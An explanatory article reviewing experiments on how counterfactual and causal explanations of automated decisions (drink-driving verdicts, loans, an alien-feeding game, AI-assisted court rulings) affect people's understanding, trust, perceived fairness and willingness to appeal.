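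In the first part, three groups received different feedback. One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. In the table, accuracy covers both parts of the experiment. Satisfaction and trust are each the total of eight ratings from 1 to 5, so they range from 8 to 40.

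| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the people were over the limit, so a participant who always gave the same answer would have been right 50% of the time. The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the difference was about four of the 80 verdicts. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. Participants were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted the app more, but they were not significantly better at predicting what it would do.

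The control group, which received no explanation, made the least accurate predictions, but its satisfaction and trust were not significantly lower than those of the counterfactual group. One of the statements these participants rated was that they understood from the explanation how the app worked. Warren and colleagues worry that some explanations could make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it.

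The small gain in accuracy is not very surprising, because each counterfactual describes a single point on the app's decision boundary. Knowing that John would have passed if he had drunk 3 units doesn't help much in judging a lighter woman who drank on an empty stomach.

Between the first and second parts, participants became more accurate on questions about gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values each, but not on questions about weight, time or units. This pattern did not differ significantly between the groups, so Warren and colleagues do not attribute it to the explanations. They suggest that advice to refused applicants should favour features with few values, because people may understand "from bad to good" better than a rise in a credit score from 3.4 to 4.6. But vaguer advice, like Dora's credit notice, does not tell applicants how much they need to improve.

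Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, with an unfamiliar one, the safety of chemicals. In their first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but again their predictions were no better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations.

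In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the new cases instead of predicting the system's. This time, counterfactuals improved accuracy more than causal explanations did. The difference is puzzling because the system was always right in both experiments, so the two tasks had the same correct answers.

### Feeding aliens

People who receive a counterfactual about their own case can act on it and see what happens. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, built a game around this kind of trial and error. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows on a good diet and shrinks on a bad one. After every second round, players see a summary of their choices, and some also see counterfactuals, which are diets that would have produced a better result.

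In the first experiment, the right diet depended on three plants. Up to five leaves of one plant made the pack grow faster, but only when combined with one or two leaves of another and at least four of a third. None of the 19 players without counterfactuals had a pack larger than two at the end of the 12 rounds, while the packs of the 20 players with counterfactuals grew on average. When the researchers asked which of the five plants mattered, players with counterfactuals classified an average of 3.0 plants correctly, compared with 1.9 for the other players and 2.5 expected from guessing.

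A second experiment, with 43 players, used a simpler rule involving only two plants. Players with counterfactuals again built up larger packs, but they were not significantly better at saying which plants mattered (3.2 against 3.0). In this game a counterfactual is also a good move, so a player can do well by copying it without working out the rule. Similarly, Ana could follow the bank's letter and get her loan without understanding the formula.

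*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the same game to test whether plausible counterfactuals teach people more than the nearest ones. A plausible counterfactual had to be a diet from the model's training data, even if a smaller change would also have worked. The researchers recruited 100 players and analysed results from 74, excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or kept giving the same answers.

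Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to work better, but players who saw the nearest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. The two groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. Their average ratings of the feedback's helpfulness were also almost the same, 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in results. The researchers suggest that small changes may be easier to take in, and that a near miss may motivate people to try harder.

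Plausibility may still matter in lending despite this result. Every diet in the game was possible, and the training data were a random sample of diets, so the "implausible" ones were just those the sample had missed. With real borrowers, some combinations of characteristics are missing from the data because they hardly ever occur, and a counterfactual that ignored this could suggest one that the borrower could never achieve.

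### Which refusals seem fair

People can understand a decision and still reject it. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied how people in the UK judge automated decisions that go against someone. In their invented cases, a computer refused a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, froze a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight.

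The researchers compared counterfactuals with three other styles of explanation. One listed the influence of each feature, another described a similar past case, and the third gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

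In one online experiment, 325 people saw a single style of explanation, or no explanation, for all their cases. The style affected how fair and appropriate they found loan decisions, but otherwise made little difference to their ratings. In another, 65 people saw all four styles together, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned down the same person. Here the style did matter. People judged decisions most harshly when the explanation was a similar past case, and the difference between these explanations and counterfactuals was the most consistent. Some people apply to several lenders, but an applicant usually gets one explanation from one lender, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to how much the style matters in practice.

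In interviews with 19 other people, one participant approved of a lender that refused a man but gave him counterfactuals, saying it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Several thought an outcome was undeserved if it depended on something the person could not control, such as gender. One participant disliked the exact figures in some explanations, seeing no reason for such a precise cut-off and calling it "mean". Participants had a more basic objection to explanations that cited a similar past case. They did not see why one employee should suffer because another had performed badly after a promotion.

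In the larger online experiment, people who thought a process fair also tended to think the outcome deserved (correlation 0.69). Fairness was less closely related to understanding (0.40). In a pilot study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), perceived fairness correlated strongly with trust in the decision-maker (0.78), but its correlation with how understandable people found the explanation was weak and not statistically significant (0.23). A weak link with understanding is not necessarily a bad sign, because someone who understands a decision well may see what is wrong with it.

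### An explained court ruling

The participants in the study by Binns and colleagues judged decisions about other people and had no opportunity to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court, assisted by AI, had ruled against them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes one group that read a process explanation of how the AI worked, another that read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third that received no explanation. Nothing in the press release suggests that either explanation was a counterfactual.

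On a seven-point scale, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation.

These effects are large, but even with an explanation, emotional confidence stayed below the middle of the scale, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing. The headline that people trust such rulings once someone explains the AI is therefore too strong.

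The researchers attribute the effect to a sense of fair treatment. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation shows that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

### What a fall in appeals could mean

Fewer appeals are a good outcome if explanations make rulings more legitimate. Some people presumably appeal because nobody has told them why they lost, and an explanation could spare them the expense. Giving reasons also treats them with respect, which is valuable even if the ruling stays the same.

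Some support for this comes from real courts. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* analysed the responses of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt more fairly treated at their hearings trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. But they also judged the outcome more favourably, and a welcome outcome may have made the hearing seem fairer.

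The same fall in appeals could also be a problem. Appeals are one way courts correct mistakes, so if explanations discourage people from appealing whether or not the ruling was right, more mistakes will stand. The Court of Justice based the European right to an explanation largely on people's need to contest decisions.

An average cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a court rules against 100 people and 20 of the rulings are wrong. The numbers of appeals below are invented.

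| | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanations that discourage everyone equally | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Explanations that help people recognise mistakes | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals by a fifth. With one kind, people leave two more wrong rulings unchallenged, while with the other they appeal five more wrong rulings to a higher court.

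The Dublin results make the less welcome interpretation more likely, because the process explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the outcome explanation. A description of how an AI system works gives people little evidence about whether it made a mistake in their own case, so much of the fall probably came from feeling fairly treated. This is not conclusive, because someone who learns that a system is generally reliable has some reason to expect that it was right this time.

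Binns and colleagues raised the possibility that a style of explanation could make decisions seem more just to people than they are. Organisations can also give misleading explanations, so a drop in complaints is not evidence that their decisions have improved.

### Experiments with wrong decisions

An experiment could distinguish between the two interpretations by making some rulings right and others wrong, explaining half of each kind, and recording who wants to appeal. Participants would need a case file in which a careful reader could find the mistake. Researchers who study overreliance routinely vary whether an AI system's advice is correct. The press release on the Dublin study mentions no such variation, and no published study appears to combine it with a measure of willingness to appeal.

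In Celar and Byrne's third and fourth experiments, the system's decisions and explanations were wrong. Participants found the explanations less helpful for decisions about drivers' drinking than for decisions about chemicals, the reverse of their opinion when the system was right. This was probably because the wrong decisions about drivers contradicted what they already knew about drinking, whereas they had no such knowledge about chemicals. Most loan applicants are in a similar position to the people judging chemicals. Ana knows her own income, but she has no experience of how well missed payments predict default. The experiments measured helpfulness and accuracy, but they didn't test whether people would challenge a decision about themselves.

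Dodge and colleagues' study of biased classifiers, *Explaining Models* (2019), gives more reason for optimism. According to Kuhl and colleagues, counterfactuals exposed the bias more clearly than lists of important features or descriptions of the data did. Warren and colleagues add that counterfactuals made people better at spotting unfairness in particular cases. If this also holds for refused applicants, counterfactuals could prompt justified complaints, though both summaries concern judgements of fairness, not decisions to complain.

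Nobody knows how people react when the case is their own. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the justice system affect the people whose cases go through them. A court could learn something just by counting successful appeals before and after it introduced explanations. In the invented example, assuming the higher court always decides correctly, successful appeals would fall from 10 to 8 if explanations discouraged everyone equally from appealing, and rise to 15 if they helped people recognise mistakes.
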